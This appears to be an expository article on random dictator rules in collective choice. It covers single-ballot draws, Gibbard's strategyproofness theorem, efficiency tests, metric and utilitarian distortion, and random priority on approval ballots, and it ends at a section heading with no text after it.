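# Random dictator rules in collective choice: single-ballot draws, random priority and the conditional utilitarian rule

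## What the random dictator principle says, and the terms needed to apply it

The random dictator principle is a way for a group to choose among several options. Each of the n people in the group has an equal share, 1/n, of the power to decide, and each option's weight is the sum of the shares given to it. In the simplest version, the group draws one member by lot and chooses that member's favorite option. The principle belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and specifically to the branch in which a vote may produce a lottery instead of a single winner. Below, "voters" are the people whose preferences count, and "outcomes" are the mutually exclusive options.

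Suppose the same three voters choose between outcomes a and b every week. Two prefer a and one prefers b. A majority vote selects a every week, so the third voter never gets their preferred outcome. If a voter drawn at random each week decided instead, b would be chosen about one week in three.

That protection leaves the group as a whole slightly worse off. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of the field, calculates the difference for this case. The average voter gets their preferred outcome with probability 2/3 under majority rule. Under the draw, the probability is 2/3 for each of the two a-voters and 1/3 for the b-voter, which averages 5/9. In exchange, the draw avoids what Brandt calls the "tyranny of the majority", though it can select b, which two of the three voters oppose.

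Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, think that whether the trade is worth it depends on the kind of decision. For rare decisions with high stakes, they accept the traditional view that a single definite winner is best and randomness is a fallback. For frequent decisions with low stakes, they consider it unfair on its face to pick a single outcome, since everyone should get some of the benefit. A narrower argument for chance does not depend on sympathy for minorities. When two voters want opposite outcomes, a rule that picks one winner without chance cannot treat both voters alike and both outcomes alike, because it has to break the tie somehow.

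In symbols, the group's decision is a mixture p that gives each outcome x a non-negative weight p(x), with the weights adding up to 1. The principle requires that p be a sum p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, where voter i's part pᵢ has total weight 1/n, all of it on outcomes that voter i likes best.

### Three ways to read a mixture

The weights can be probabilities. For example, friends who cannot agree on a restaurant can pick one at random, with each restaurant's chance equal to its weight. Brandt writes that drawing lots seems natural in this case but would probably be controversial for electing a political leader.

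They can also be shares of time. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, mention a seminar whose organisers poll the participants on the best weekday and then hold 10% of the meetings on Wednesdays, 50% on Thursdays and 40% on Fridays.

The weights can also divide a budget, as when a city splits a fixed sum among a library, a sports centre and a concert hall.

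The mathematics is the same in all three cases, but voters receive different things. A voter in the minority gets a definite share of a timetable or a budget, but only a chance in a one-off lottery, and may well have nothing after the draw. As Brandt points out, the complaint that the draw may impose something most voters oppose also applies only to an actual lottery.

### Ballots, and the point where the principle runs out

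How much the principle settles depends on what voters may write on the ballot. A strict ranking lists the outcomes from best to worst without ties. A weak ranking allows ties. An approval ballot only divides the outcomes into liked and disliked, so it is a weak ranking with two levels. The approval ballot requires the least information from voters, and much of the work on mixtures uses it, following *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2003).

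When rankings are strict, the principle fully determines the mixture. Every voter has exactly one favourite, which receives that voter's 1/n share, so the weight of an outcome is the fraction of voters who rank it first. This rule is called random dictatorship. If three voters rank a first and two rank b first, the mixture is 3/5 on a and 2/5 on b.

If the drawn voter's ballot approves both a and b, the draw rules out every other outcome but does not choose between these two. The drawn voter is indifferent between them, but other voters may care a great deal. Such ties are unavoidable when a group assigns rooms or jobs to its members because, as Brandt notes, each person is indifferent among all the assignments that give them the same room or job.

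Random priority lets the other voters, in random order, narrow down the outcomes the first voter has left open. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter's share to whichever of that voter's liked outcomes are liked by the largest number of voters. These and other ways of choosing among a voter's liked outcomes can turn the same ballots into different mixtures.

### Terms for judging a mixture

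To compare such rules one has to know what makes one mixture better than another for a given voter. On approval ballots the answer is short. A voter's utility is the total weight on the outcomes that the voter likes:

uᵢ(p) = the sum of p(x) over all outcomes x that voter i likes.

If the mixture puts 1/2 on a, 1/4 on b and 1/4 on d, a voter who likes b and d has utility 1/2. In a lottery, this is the probability of getting something the voter likes, and in a timetable, it is the fraction of the time that suits the voter. For club meetings, it is the share of meetings a member can attend, which is plausibly all that matters. The measure is cruder for public projects, as Aziz and colleagues concede in *Fair mixing*, because it cannot represent projects that are worth more together than apart.

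A voter who ranks a over b over c has not said whether b is nearly as good as a or nearly as bad as c. When only rankings are known, mixtures are therefore usually compared by stochastic dominance. One mixture stochastically dominates another for a voter if, for every outcome x, it gives at least as much weight to the outcomes the voter finds at least as good as x, and for some x it gives more. For the voter above, half a and half c dominates half b and half c, because the chance of getting a is higher and the chance of getting a or b is the same. The dominant mixture gives at least as high an expected utility under every set of utility numbers that fits the ranking.

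Many pairs of mixtures remain incomparable. For example, neither b for certain nor an even lottery on a and c dominates the other, and two people with the same ranking could reasonably choose differently. With approval ballots, any two mixtures can be compared, because only the total weight on liked outcomes matters. This is a large part of why the theory for approval ballots is much simpler.

There are two tests for waste in a mixture. The weaker one concerns individual outcomes. An outcome is dominated if some other outcome is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one, and a mixture is ex post efficient if it puts no weight on dominated outcomes. A rule that handles ties carelessly can fail even this test. Suppose voter 1 likes a and b, voter 2 likes only b, and a drawn voter with two favourites tosses a coin. Then a receives weight 1/4, although b is as good for voter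 1 and better for voter 2. Brandt warns that splitting a drawn voter's share evenly among that voter's favourites can cause the same problem.

The stronger test, called simply efficiency, compares whole mixtures before any draw. For approval ballots, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, call a mixture p efficient if no other mixture q has uᵢ(q) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every voter i and uᵢ(q) > uᵢ(p) for at least one. In the coin-toss case, moving the weight 1/4 from a to b is such an improvement. For rankings, stochastic dominance replaces the comparison of utilities. Every efficient mixture is ex post efficient, but the converse fails, as the five-voter example below shows.

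A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Ordinary plurality voting fails: a voter whose favourite has no hope does better by naming the preferable of the two front-runners. Random dictatorship passes, because a voter who names anything but the true favourite only moves weight 1/n to something worse, and leaves the other shares where they were. (By a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1977, it is essentially the only ex post efficient rule for strict rankings that passes.)

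For rankings, this definition requires the honest ballot to produce a mixture at least as good as any that a false ballot could produce, under every set of utility numbers that fits the ranking. Brandt also gives a weaker version, in which a lie counts as successful only if the resulting mixture stochastically dominates the honest one. The two versions coincide on approval ballots because any two mixtures can be compared there.

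The last term, individual fair share, is a fairness condition. A mixture meets it if every voter's utility is at least 1/n, so in a group of ten, each voter likes outcomes that together have at least a tenth of the weight. A majority vote fails this condition whenever a voter dislikes the winner. Any rule built on the random dictator principle meets it, however the rule handles ties, because each voter's own 1/n share goes to outcomes that voter likes. It is a weak condition, and Duddy (2015) argued in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences* that rules can meet it and still be unfair to groups. There are stronger fair share axioms for groups.

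### Five voters and four outcomes

The running example uses these approval ballots from *Fair mixing*. A 1 means that the voter likes the outcome.

| Voter | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voters who like it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

(The original has a fifth outcome, liked by voters 1 and 5 alone. Since d pleases both of them and voter 2 as well, the fifth outcome is dominated, and nothing is lost by leaving it out.)

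None of the four outcomes is dominated. Voters 3 and 5 like b, so an outcome that dominated it would have to please both of them and at least one other voter, but no other outcome pleases both. Similarly, only voters 1 and 4 like c, and no other outcome pleases both, since a pleases 4 but not 1 and d pleases 1 but not 4. Every mixture of the four outcomes therefore passes the ex post test.

The mixture with half the weight on b and half on c gives voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 utility 1/2 each and voter 2 utility 0. Suppose the weight on b moves to a and the weight on c moves to d. Voter 3 loses b and gains a, voter 4 loses c and gains a, voter 1 loses c and gains d, and voter 5 loses b and gains d, so all four still have utility 1/2. Voter 2's utility rises from 0 to 1/2.

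The table shows why. Together, b and c please each of voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 exactly once. Together, a and d do the same and also please voter 2. Using both b and c is therefore wasteful, although neither is wasteful alone.

Whether this matters depends partly on what the probabilities represent. If the group holds a single lottery and b is drawn, no other outcome would have been better for some and worse for none, so voter 2 can complain only about the odds. But if a, b, c and d are meeting times and the club alternates between b and c, voter 2 misses every meeting and nobody gains from it. Passing the ex post test is therefore little reassurance when the probabilities are shares of a timetable or a budget.

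The argument works for any positive weights on b and c, not just one half each, because one can move the smaller of the two weights out of each and into a and d. Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, states that a mixture of these four outcomes is inefficient if and only if b and c both have positive weight.

The "only if" half follows from a test that Brandl and colleagues give. A mixture is efficient exactly when each voter can be assigned a positive number so that the mixture maximises the sum of utilities multiplied by those numbers. That sum is largest when the mixture uses only outcomes with the highest score, where an outcome's score is the total of the numbers assigned to the voters who like it. If voters 1 to 5 have the numbers 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, then a, b and d each score 3 and c scores 2, so any mixture of a, b and d is efficient. With the numbers 1, 1, 1, 2,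 1, a, c and d each score 3 and b scores 2, so any mixture of a, c and d is efficient too. No choice of positive numbers gives both b and c the highest score, because the combined score of a and d always exceeds that of b and c by voter 2's number.

On approval ballots, the two tests agree whenever there are at most four voters or at most three outcomes, a result that *Fair mixing* credits to Duddy. The smallest case in which they can disagree therefore has five voters and four outcomes. *Fair mixing* also shows that, for any number of voters and outcomes, every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient if the outcomes can be put in a line so that each voter likes an unbroken stretch of it. Meeting times in a day meet this condition if each member is free for one continuous period. The five-voter example does not meet it, because its two-outcome ballots pair a with b, b with d, d with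 c and c with a, and no line keeps all four pairs adjacent. For preferences in general, *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) shows that the two tests agree whenever at most three outcomes are undominated.

The principle allows more than one mixture in this example, because only voter 2 likes a single outcome and the other four voters can choose where their shares go. If voters 3 and 5 give their shares to b, voters 1 and 4 give theirs to c, and voter 2's goes to d, the mixture is 2/5 on b, 2/5 on c and 1/5 on d. Voter 2 then has utility 1/5. If voters 3 and 4 instead choose a, and voters 1 and 5 join voter 2 on d, the mixture is 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d. In both cases, voters 1 and 5 have utility 3/5 and voters 3 and 4 have 2/5. Voter 2's utility rises to 3/5 in the second case solely because the other four broke their ties differently.

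## When every voter has one favourite: drawing a single ballot

When all rankings are strict, the organisers of a random dictatorship put the ballots in a hat, draw one, and carry out its top-ranked outcome. Suppose five of ten voters rank a first, three rank b first and two rank c first. Then a is chosen with probability 1/2, b with probability 3/10 and c with probability 1/5. Lower rankings don't affect these probabilities, so each voter need only write down their favourite.

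A voter gains nothing by casting a false ballot, because the ballot matters only if the organisers draw it, and then it alone decides the outcome. If a voter prefers c to b and b to a, but votes for b because c has little support, the vote only moves a probability of 1/10 from c to b, which the voter likes less.

This argument doesn't require voters to have equal chances, but the organisers must fix those chances before anyone votes. It fails if one ballot can change how much the others count. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, study a rule called proportional to squares, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to the square of its number of first places. In the example the squares are 25, 9 and 4. Suppose a voter values c at 1, b at 0.9 and a at 0. Voting honestly for c gives this voter an expected utility of about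 0.32. Switching to b gives about 0.37, because it raises b's square from 9 to 16 and makes a less likely.

Fixed shares also cap what one voter can do to the result. Changing a single ballot changes the probability of any result by at most 1/n, which Sakaue, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below Three*, list as a privacy guarantee for a vote in which the organisers announce only the winner. (The guarantee has a hole of exactly that size. If the winner is something only one person could have wanted, everyone knows whose ballot came out of the hat.)

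### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, identified the other strategyproof rules for strict rankings, which are all built from two basic types.

- A rule is **unilateral** if only one voter's ballot can affect the mixture. A dictatorship is unilateral. So is a rule that always puts half the weight on voter 1's first choice and half on voter 1's second.
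- A rule is **duple** if all the weight stays on one fixed pair of outcomes, whatever the ballots. A majority vote between a and b that ignores every other outcome is duple.

The theorem is that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a probability mixture of rules that are each localized, nonperverse, and either unilateral or duple. In a probability mixture, the group picks one of these rules at random, with odds that do not depend on the ballots, and applies it. A rule is nonperverse if moving an outcome up one place on a ballot never lowers that outcome's weight. It is localized if, for any k, reordering the top k outcomes on a ballot among themselves, or the outcomes below them among themselves, does not change the total weight of those top k outcomes.

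Drawing a ballot at random is a mixture of unilateral rules. Gibbard's example of the other kind of rule is to draw two outcomes from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. A voter who casts a false ballot can then only help the outcome they like less. Tossing a coin to choose between these two procedures gives a third strategyproof rule. Gibbard called all three "unattractive" but argued that no strategyproof rule is fundamentally better.

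The two-outcome draw can select an outcome that every voter likes less than another. If everyone ranks a first, b second and c third, the draw may still produce b and c, and then b wins. Ex post efficiency rules this out. By a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, every strategyproof and ex post efficient rule for three or more outcomes is a random dictatorship, meaning a probability mixture of dictatorships, possibly with unequal chances. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, each of the n voters has a 1/n chance of being the dictator.

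The corollary follows from the theorem in two steps. Suppose first that the mixture contains a duple rule for the pair x and y. If every voter ranks some third outcome z above both, then x and y are dominated, but the duple rule still gives them weight, so ex post efficiency fails. Now suppose the mixture contains a unilateral rule for voter k that sometimes gives weight to y although k ranks x higher. If all the other voters also rank x above y, then y is dominated but keeps its weight, because the rule depends only on k's ballot. Each part of the mixture must therefore put all its weight on one voter's top choice. The first step needs a third outcome. With only two, the corollary is false, since a simple majority vote is then both strategyproof and ex post efficient.

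Whether this is good news is a matter of taste. Gibbard thought any mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, see it more favourably. The only strategyproof rules without chance for three or more possible winners are dictatorships by one fixed person, whereas chance at least lets voters share the dictator's power equally.

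### The reasoning through swaps

Gibbard's proof uses the smallest possible lie, swapping two adjacent outcomes on a ballot. Suppose a voter ranks x directly above y but reports y directly above x. Let W be the set of outcomes the voter ranks above both.

The swap cannot change the total weight of W. If it raised that weight, a voter who finds everything in W excellent and everything else nearly worthless would gain by swapping. If it lowered the weight, a voter with similarly extreme tastes who truly ranks y above x would gain by reporting the opposite order. The same argument applies to every set of outcomes that fills the top places both before and after the swap, so every outcome except x and y keeps its weight, and any weight that moves must move between x and y. If it moved from y to x, a voter who truly prefers x would gain by swapping, so it can only move to y, the outcome that rose.

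These two conditions are also sufficient. A voter can turn the true ranking into any false one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring outcomes, each time lifting an outcome over one the voter truly prefers. Each swap shifts weight, if any, from a better outcome to a worse one, so the false ranking cannot help the voter.

The split into unilateral and duple rules follows from what the size of a shift can depend on. Suppose voter k swaps x and y, while voter j may or may not have swapped a different pair, w and z. At least one of x and y, say y, is outside j's pair. Voter j's swap does not change y's weight, either before or after k's swap, so k's swap adds the same amount to y whether or not j has swapped. The size of the shift therefore depends only on k's own ranking and on which other voters prefer x to y. Gibbard shows that it is the sum of two terms, one for each of these influences. The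 term for k's own ranking leads to the unilateral rules, and the term for the other voters' preferences between x and y leads to the duple rules.

### Ballots that carry utility numbers

Letting voters report how strongly they feel, which a ranking leaves out, does not permit a better rule. Aanund Hylland showed this in 1980 in an unpublished paper, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. In their version, there are at least three outcomes, and each voter reports a utility for every outcome, scaled so that a unique favourite gets 1 and the worst outcome gets 0. A rule is unanimous if an outcome that is everyone's favourite wins for certain, which is a weaker demand than ex post efficiency. They prove that a rule for such ballots is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship.

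The swap argument no longer works, because changing one number on a ballot could in principle shift the weight of every outcome. The proof starts instead with two voters, the first with favourite a and the second with favourite c. The second voter values a at 1 − η, where η is small. If this voter falsely named a as favourite, the two ballots would agree and a would be chosen for certain. An honest ballot must therefore give this voter an expected value of at least 1 − η. As η shrinks, the weight on everything other than a and c has to vanish. Similar comparisons show that the split between a and c is the same for all pairs of favourites, and that no third outcome ever gets any weight. For more than two voters, the proof merges two of them into one and argues by induction.

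The proof relies on voters being able to distinguish arbitrarily small differences in utility. If any two outcomes that differ in utility must differ by at least some fixed amount, Dutta and colleagues construct a strategyproof and unanimous rule that is not a random dictatorship. But as that minimum difference shrinks to zero, any sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship wherever it has a limit.

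### The shared second choice

Suppose two voters have opposite favourites and agree on a good compromise.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter 2's utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Drawing a ballot selects a or c with probability 1/2 each, which gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5. Choosing b would give each voter 0.9, but the draw never selects b because it is nobody's first choice.

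The problem gets worse with more voters. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but all rank the same other outcome second. The draw never selects that outcome, because it is nobody's favourite. If each voter values their own favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.9 and everyone else's favourites at 0, the draw gives each voter an expected utility of 0.001.

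The draw passes the stronger of the two tests for waste when only the voters' rankings are known. A mixture that is at least as good as the draw for voter 1 by stochastic dominance must put a weight of at least 1/2 on a, and one that is at least as good for voter 2 must put at least 1/2 on c. Only the draw's own mixture does both. The same reasoning covers any number of voters with strict rankings, because a dominating mixture would have to give every voter's favourite at least the weight the draw gives it, and those weights already add up to 1.

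The draw passes the test because the ballots contain only rankings, not the figure 0.9. If b were worth 0.1 to each voter, the rankings would be the same and the draw would be far better than b, at 0.5 against 0.1. A mixture fails the stochastic dominance test only if some alternative is better under all utility numbers that fit the rankings, and b is better only under some of them. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a random dictatorship serves its voters well.

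Gibbard's second corollary replaces ex post efficiency with a test on utilities that requires that no other mixture give every voter a higher expected utility. He proved that, with three or more outcomes, a strategyproof rule that always passes this test must be a dictatorship in which the same voter always decides. A random dictatorship can fail the test when some voter k has a chance α strictly between 0 and 1 of being drawn. Suppose k ranks x first, everyone else ranks z first, and each side values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. The draw gives k an expected utility of α and the others 1 − α. If y is worth slightly more than α to k and slightly more than 1 − α to everyone else, they would all prefer y for certain to the draw.

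### How much total welfare the draw loses

Examples like this show that a rule can do badly, and distortion measures how badly. Suppose voters have exact utilities or costs but report only rankings. For utilities, a rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable total to the rule's expected total, over all rankings and all utilities consistent with them. For costs, the ratio is inverted, so that 1 is always perfect. The two main versions of distortion make different assumptions about the unreported numbers, and random dictatorship performs very differently under each.

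In the **metric** version, voters and outcomes are points in a space, and the distance from a voter to an outcome measures how bad that outcome is for the voter. The space can be a town where people vote on where to put a library, or a map of political positions. Anshelevich and Postl proved that random dictatorship with n voters has a metric distortion of 3 − 2/n, so the expected total distance is always less than three times the smallest possible.

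For the proof, let x be the best outcome, y another outcome at distance D from x, and n_y the number of voters who rank y first.

1. A voter who ranks y first is at least D/2 from x, since the distances to x and y must add up to at least D and y is no farther away than x. The total cost of x is therefore at least half the sum of n_y × D over all outcomes y.
2. Choosing y instead of x costs each voter at most D extra, and costs the n_y voters who rank y first nothing extra. The added cost is at most (n − 1) × D.
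3. The draw selects y with probability n_y/n. The expected added cost is thus at most (1 − 1/n) times the sum of n_y × D, which by step 1 is at most 2 − 2/n times the cost of x. Adding the cost of x itself gives 3 − 2/n.

The bound is exact. Suppose x and y are two kilometres apart, with nine voters at x and a tenth halfway between them, leaning very slightly towards y. The total distance is 1 km for x and 19 km for y. The draw selects y one time in ten, so the expected total is 0.9 + 1.9 = 2.8 km, which is 3 − 2/10 times the total for x.

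No rule without chance can guarantee a factor below 3, as the draw does, and plurality voting can be off by a factor of 2m − 1, where m is the number of outcomes. Anshelevich and Postl also show that the draw does better when voters have clear favourites. If each voter's distance to their first choice is at most α times the distance to their second, the bound falls to 2 + α − 2/n. When a committee elects one of its own members as chair, each voter is also a candidate, so α is 0 and the bound is below 2.

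The draw keeps its guarantee even when the options appear one at a time. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, consider a committee that interviews applicants in turn and must each time either keep its current choice or permanently replace it with the new applicant. The committee can draw one member at random at the start and always hold on to that member's favourite so far, which gives the same 3 − 2/n. No deterministic rule can guarantee better than √13, or about 3.6, in this setting.

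Other rules that use chance now do considerably better on ordinary elections. The best bound on distortion stood at about 2.753 for more than three years, until *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) lowered it to 2.5. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) then lowered it to 2.1248. No rule can go below 2.11264, so there is little room for further improvement. The rule that reaches 2.1248 extends an idea from committee elections. A defender draws several outcomes from a mixture, an attacker names one challenger, and a random voter picks a favourite from all of them. The mixture that defends best is the result of the vote.

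Such improvements require choosing compromises. Cai and colleagues note that no rule that always selects some voter's top choice can guarantee a metric distortion below 3. The improvements also require giving up strategyproofness. If all voters are located at their common favourite, its cost is zero, so a rule that gives any probability to an outcome elsewhere has infinite distortion. A rule with finite metric distortion must therefore be unanimous, and with three or more outcomes the only strategyproof unanimous rules are random dictatorships. Among these, giving every voter an equal chance of being drawn yields the lowest distortion. Requiring strategyproofness raises the best guaranteed distortion from about 2.12 to 3.

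The **utilitarian** version does not use geometry. Each voter has non-negative utilities that add up to 1, and the aim is to maximise total utility. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) collects the results for both versions. The utilitarian distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to m^(3/2), compared with √m for the best randomised rules.

| Rule | Metric distortion | Utilitarian distortion grows like |
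|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n | m^(3/2) |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | m² |
| Best possible without chance | 3 | m² |
| Best possible with chance | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 | √m |

An example with 100 outcomes and 9,900 voters shows how the draw can lose so much. Of these voters, 9,000 are nearly indifferent. Their favourites are spread evenly over 30 outcomes, and each voter values their favourite and the same 39 filler outcomes at 1/40 each. The other 900 voters have favourites spread evenly over 30 further outcomes, and each values their favourite at 1/2 and a common compromise b at 1/2. The total utility of b is 450, while each favourite of the first group has a total of 7.5 and each favourite of the second group has a total of 15. The draw therefore achieves about 8.2 on average, and the total for b is about 55 times as high.

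The thousand voters with a shared second choice show why the two versions disagree. If each voter has utility 1/2 for their favourite and 1/2 for the compromise, the compromise has a total of 500 and any favourite has 1/2, a ratio of 1,000. If the same voters are instead placed in a space, each at distance 1 from both their favourite and the compromise, everybody else's favourite is at most 3 away, because one can travel through the compromise. The ratio then cannot exceed 2.998. Geometry limits how bad another person's favourite can be for someone who finds the compromise acceptable. The draw is nearly as good as any rule without chance if that limit is realistic, and much worse than the alternatives if it is not. The limit may be realistic for the site of a library, but Gkatzelis and colleagues point out that it can fail even there, for instance if people care about what else is near the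 site. They construct a rule that comes close to the √m rate on utilities with a metric distortion only slightly above 3, though by the argument above it cannot be strategyproof.

Both versions assume that voters rank outcomes without error. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, let them make mistakes. A voter puts an outcome first with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is its utility, between 0 and 1, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. For a fixed β, the distortion of random dictatorship grows in proportion to m. That is slower than m^(3/2), but the Borda and Copeland rules improve far more. Borda scores an outcome by how many others each voter ranks below it, and Copeland by how many others it beats in majority votes. Their utilitarian distortion has no upper limit without errors, but with errors it stays below a bound that does not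 depend on m, about 2.6 when β is 2.

The draw does badly because it uses only one voter's first choice, where an error does the most damage. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, all voters value one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, and β is 2. Each voter then ranks the good outcome first only about 7% of the time, so the draw selects it with the same probability. In a large electorate, the good outcome still beats every other outcome by a wide margin in pairwise votes.

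### What weaker requirements allow

The theorem leaves only random dictatorships, so any other rule has to give up part of what the theorem assumes. Brandt and colleagues keep strategyproofness and relax efficiency by allowing a dominated outcome some probability, up to a limit. They prove that if this limit is (1 − ε)/m, where m is the number of outcomes, a strategyproof rule for three or more outcomes must still use random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With four outcomes and a limit of 5%, for example, ε is 0.8, so the rule must use random dictatorship with probability at least 80%.

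They also ask how much probability a strategyproof rule can guarantee to a Condorcet winner, an outcome that beats every other outcome in a head-to-head majority vote. A good shared second choice is often a Condorcet winner, but random dictatorship may give it zero probability. With at least three voters and three outcomes, the highest possible guarantee is 2/m, where m is the number of outcomes. Among rules that treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike, only the randomized Copeland rule achieves this. It chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the number of majority contests that outcome wins. This is equivalent to Gibbard's procedure of drawing two outcomes at random and holding a majority vote between them, in which a Condorcet winner is drawn with probability 2/m and wins whenever it is drawn.

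The Condorcet winner can be guaranteed a probability of 2/3 with three outcomes but only 1/5 with ten, and a rule that gives it 1/5 in the ten-outcome case must sometimes give a dominated outcome nearly 18%. Mixing the randomized Copeland rule with the uniform random dictatorship gives the best available trade-offs between favouring the Condorcet winner and avoiding dominated outcomes, but none of them is very appealing when there are many outcomes.

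Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, relaxes strategyproofness instead, requiring only that voters with certain kinds of utilities cannot gain by lying. One of his rules is the ordinary draw with an exception: an outcome that all but k voters rank first wins for certain. With k = 1, suppose that eight of ten voters rank b first, one ranks a first, and the last prefers c to b and b to a. If the last voter is honest, a ballot is drawn at random, but if they falsely vote for b, b is certain to win. The lie replaces a one-in-ten chance of c and a one-in-ten chance of a with b, so it benefits this voter only if they prefer b to a more strongly than they prefer c to b.

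Voters who care much more about their favourite than about the differences among the other outcomes therefore have no reason to lie under this rule, but voters whose second choice is worth 0.9 do. Lederer shows that this is unavoidable. If the rule must also give voters who are almost indifferent between their top two no reason to lie, and be ex post efficient, it cannot guarantee an outcome a probability much higher than the fraction of voters who rank it first.

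Another option is to have the vote select a shortlist, from which a later procedure picks the final outcome. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) study such rules in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*. If voters may hold any beliefs about the outcomes' chances at the later stage, only random dictatorship is strategyproof and unanimous. If they all regard the shortlisted outcomes as equally likely to win, so are random bi-dictatorial rules, which draw a pair of voters with fixed odds and shortlist their two favourites. With exactly three outcomes and at least four voters, a still larger family of rules qualifies. None of these rules shortlists an outcome that is nobody's favourite, so the shared second choice is still left out. If a fair coin later decides between the two shortlisted favourites, the final odds under a bi-dictatorial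 rule are again those of a random dictatorship.

Chen and Wang (2026), *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere*, study a setting where real compromise is possible. The outcomes are all the directions in a space, represented by points on a sphere, and voters are happier the closer the chosen direction is to their ideal. One application is choosing the weights of a public index whose variance is fixed. Chen and Wang require honesty only from voters who are risk-neutral or risk-averse. Under this requirement, any rule in two dimensions that respects unanimity must be a random dictatorship. In any dimension, an efficient rule must act as a random dictatorship whenever the voters hold at most three different ideals.

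In four or more dimensions, if efficiency is required only when voters have at most two different ideals, there are other truthful rules for groups of three or more. These rules draw a small committee of odd size, find a compromise by majority votes among its members, and place the remaining randomness at right angles to all the members' ideals, where it makes no difference to them. If three voters' ideals point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, a random dictatorship gives each voter alignment 1 with probability 1/3 and −1/2 with probability 2/3, while the committee rule gives each voter 0 for certain. Both average 0, so the committee rule's only advantage here is that it removes the risk.

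Gibbard's theorem also depends on strict rankings, and he showed that it fails without them. For example, a rule can make one voter dictator and have a second voter choose among the dictator's favourites when there are several. Neither can gain by lying, yet the rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, because the second voter's ballot matters only when the dictator reports a tie for first place. The theorem still applies to ballots without ties, so with three or more outcomes, a strategyproof and ex post efficient rule for weak rankings must act as a random dictatorship when nobody reports a tie. Its designer can choose only what happens when somebody does, within limits set by further impossibility results.

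## When the drawn voter is indifferent: letting further voters decide in random order

If the drawn voter has several favourites, the organisers can draw a second voter to choose among them, then a third if the second is also indifferent, and so on. This rule is called random priority, or random serial dictatorship. In the earlier coin-toss example, voter 2 would break voter 1's tie, so b would always win and the dominated outcome a would have zero probability.

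The full procedure has four steps.

1. The organisers put all n voters in a random order, with each of the n! possible orders equally likely.
2. The first voter keeps their favourites and strikes out every other outcome.
3. Each later voter keeps the best of the outcomes that are still on the list and strikes out the rest.
4. The outcome left at the end wins. If several are left, every voter is indifferent among them, and an even lottery picks one.

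Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*, define an outcome's weight as the number of orders in which it wins, divided by n!. They assume that no two outcomes are tied on every ballot, so they don't need the even lottery.

*Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* defines the rule by comparing outcomes in pairs. For any given order of voters, the first voter who is not indifferent between x and y decides which of them is ahead, and the winner is the outcome that no other is ahead of. If there are only two outcomes, indifferent voters therefore have no effect. For example, if three of ten voters prefer a, one prefers b and six are indifferent, the first of the four voters with a preference decides, so a wins with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4.

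Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, write the rule as a recursive formula. Let S be the set of voters who have not had their turn, X the outcomes still on the list, and bestᵢ(X) the outcomes in X that voter i ranks highest. Then

RP(S, X) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all voters i in S of RP(S without i, bestᵢ(X)),

and when no voters are left, RP is the even lottery on X. The group's mixture is RP(all voters, all outcomes).

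The formula also shows how the rule fits the random dictator principle. At the first step, each voter i assigns a 1/n share of the probability to i's favourites. The other n − 1 voters divide that share by running the same procedure among themselves, with only i's favourites as options.

On approval ballots, a voter who likes at least one outcome on the list strikes out every outcome they don't like, and is then certain to like the winner. A voter who likes none of the listed outcomes is indifferent among them and strikes out nothing, and the procedure moves on to the next voter. Aziz and colleagues call such a voter irrelevant in *Fair mixing*.

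Whether a voter is irrelevant depends on the order. In the five-voter example, suppose the order is 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. Voter 3 leaves a and b on the list. Voters 1 and 2 like neither, so they are irrelevant. Voter 5 likes b and strikes out a. Voter 4 likes a but not b, and is irrelevant because a has been struck out. If voter 4 had come before voter 5, a would have won and voter 5 would have been irrelevant.

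### The five-voter example in full

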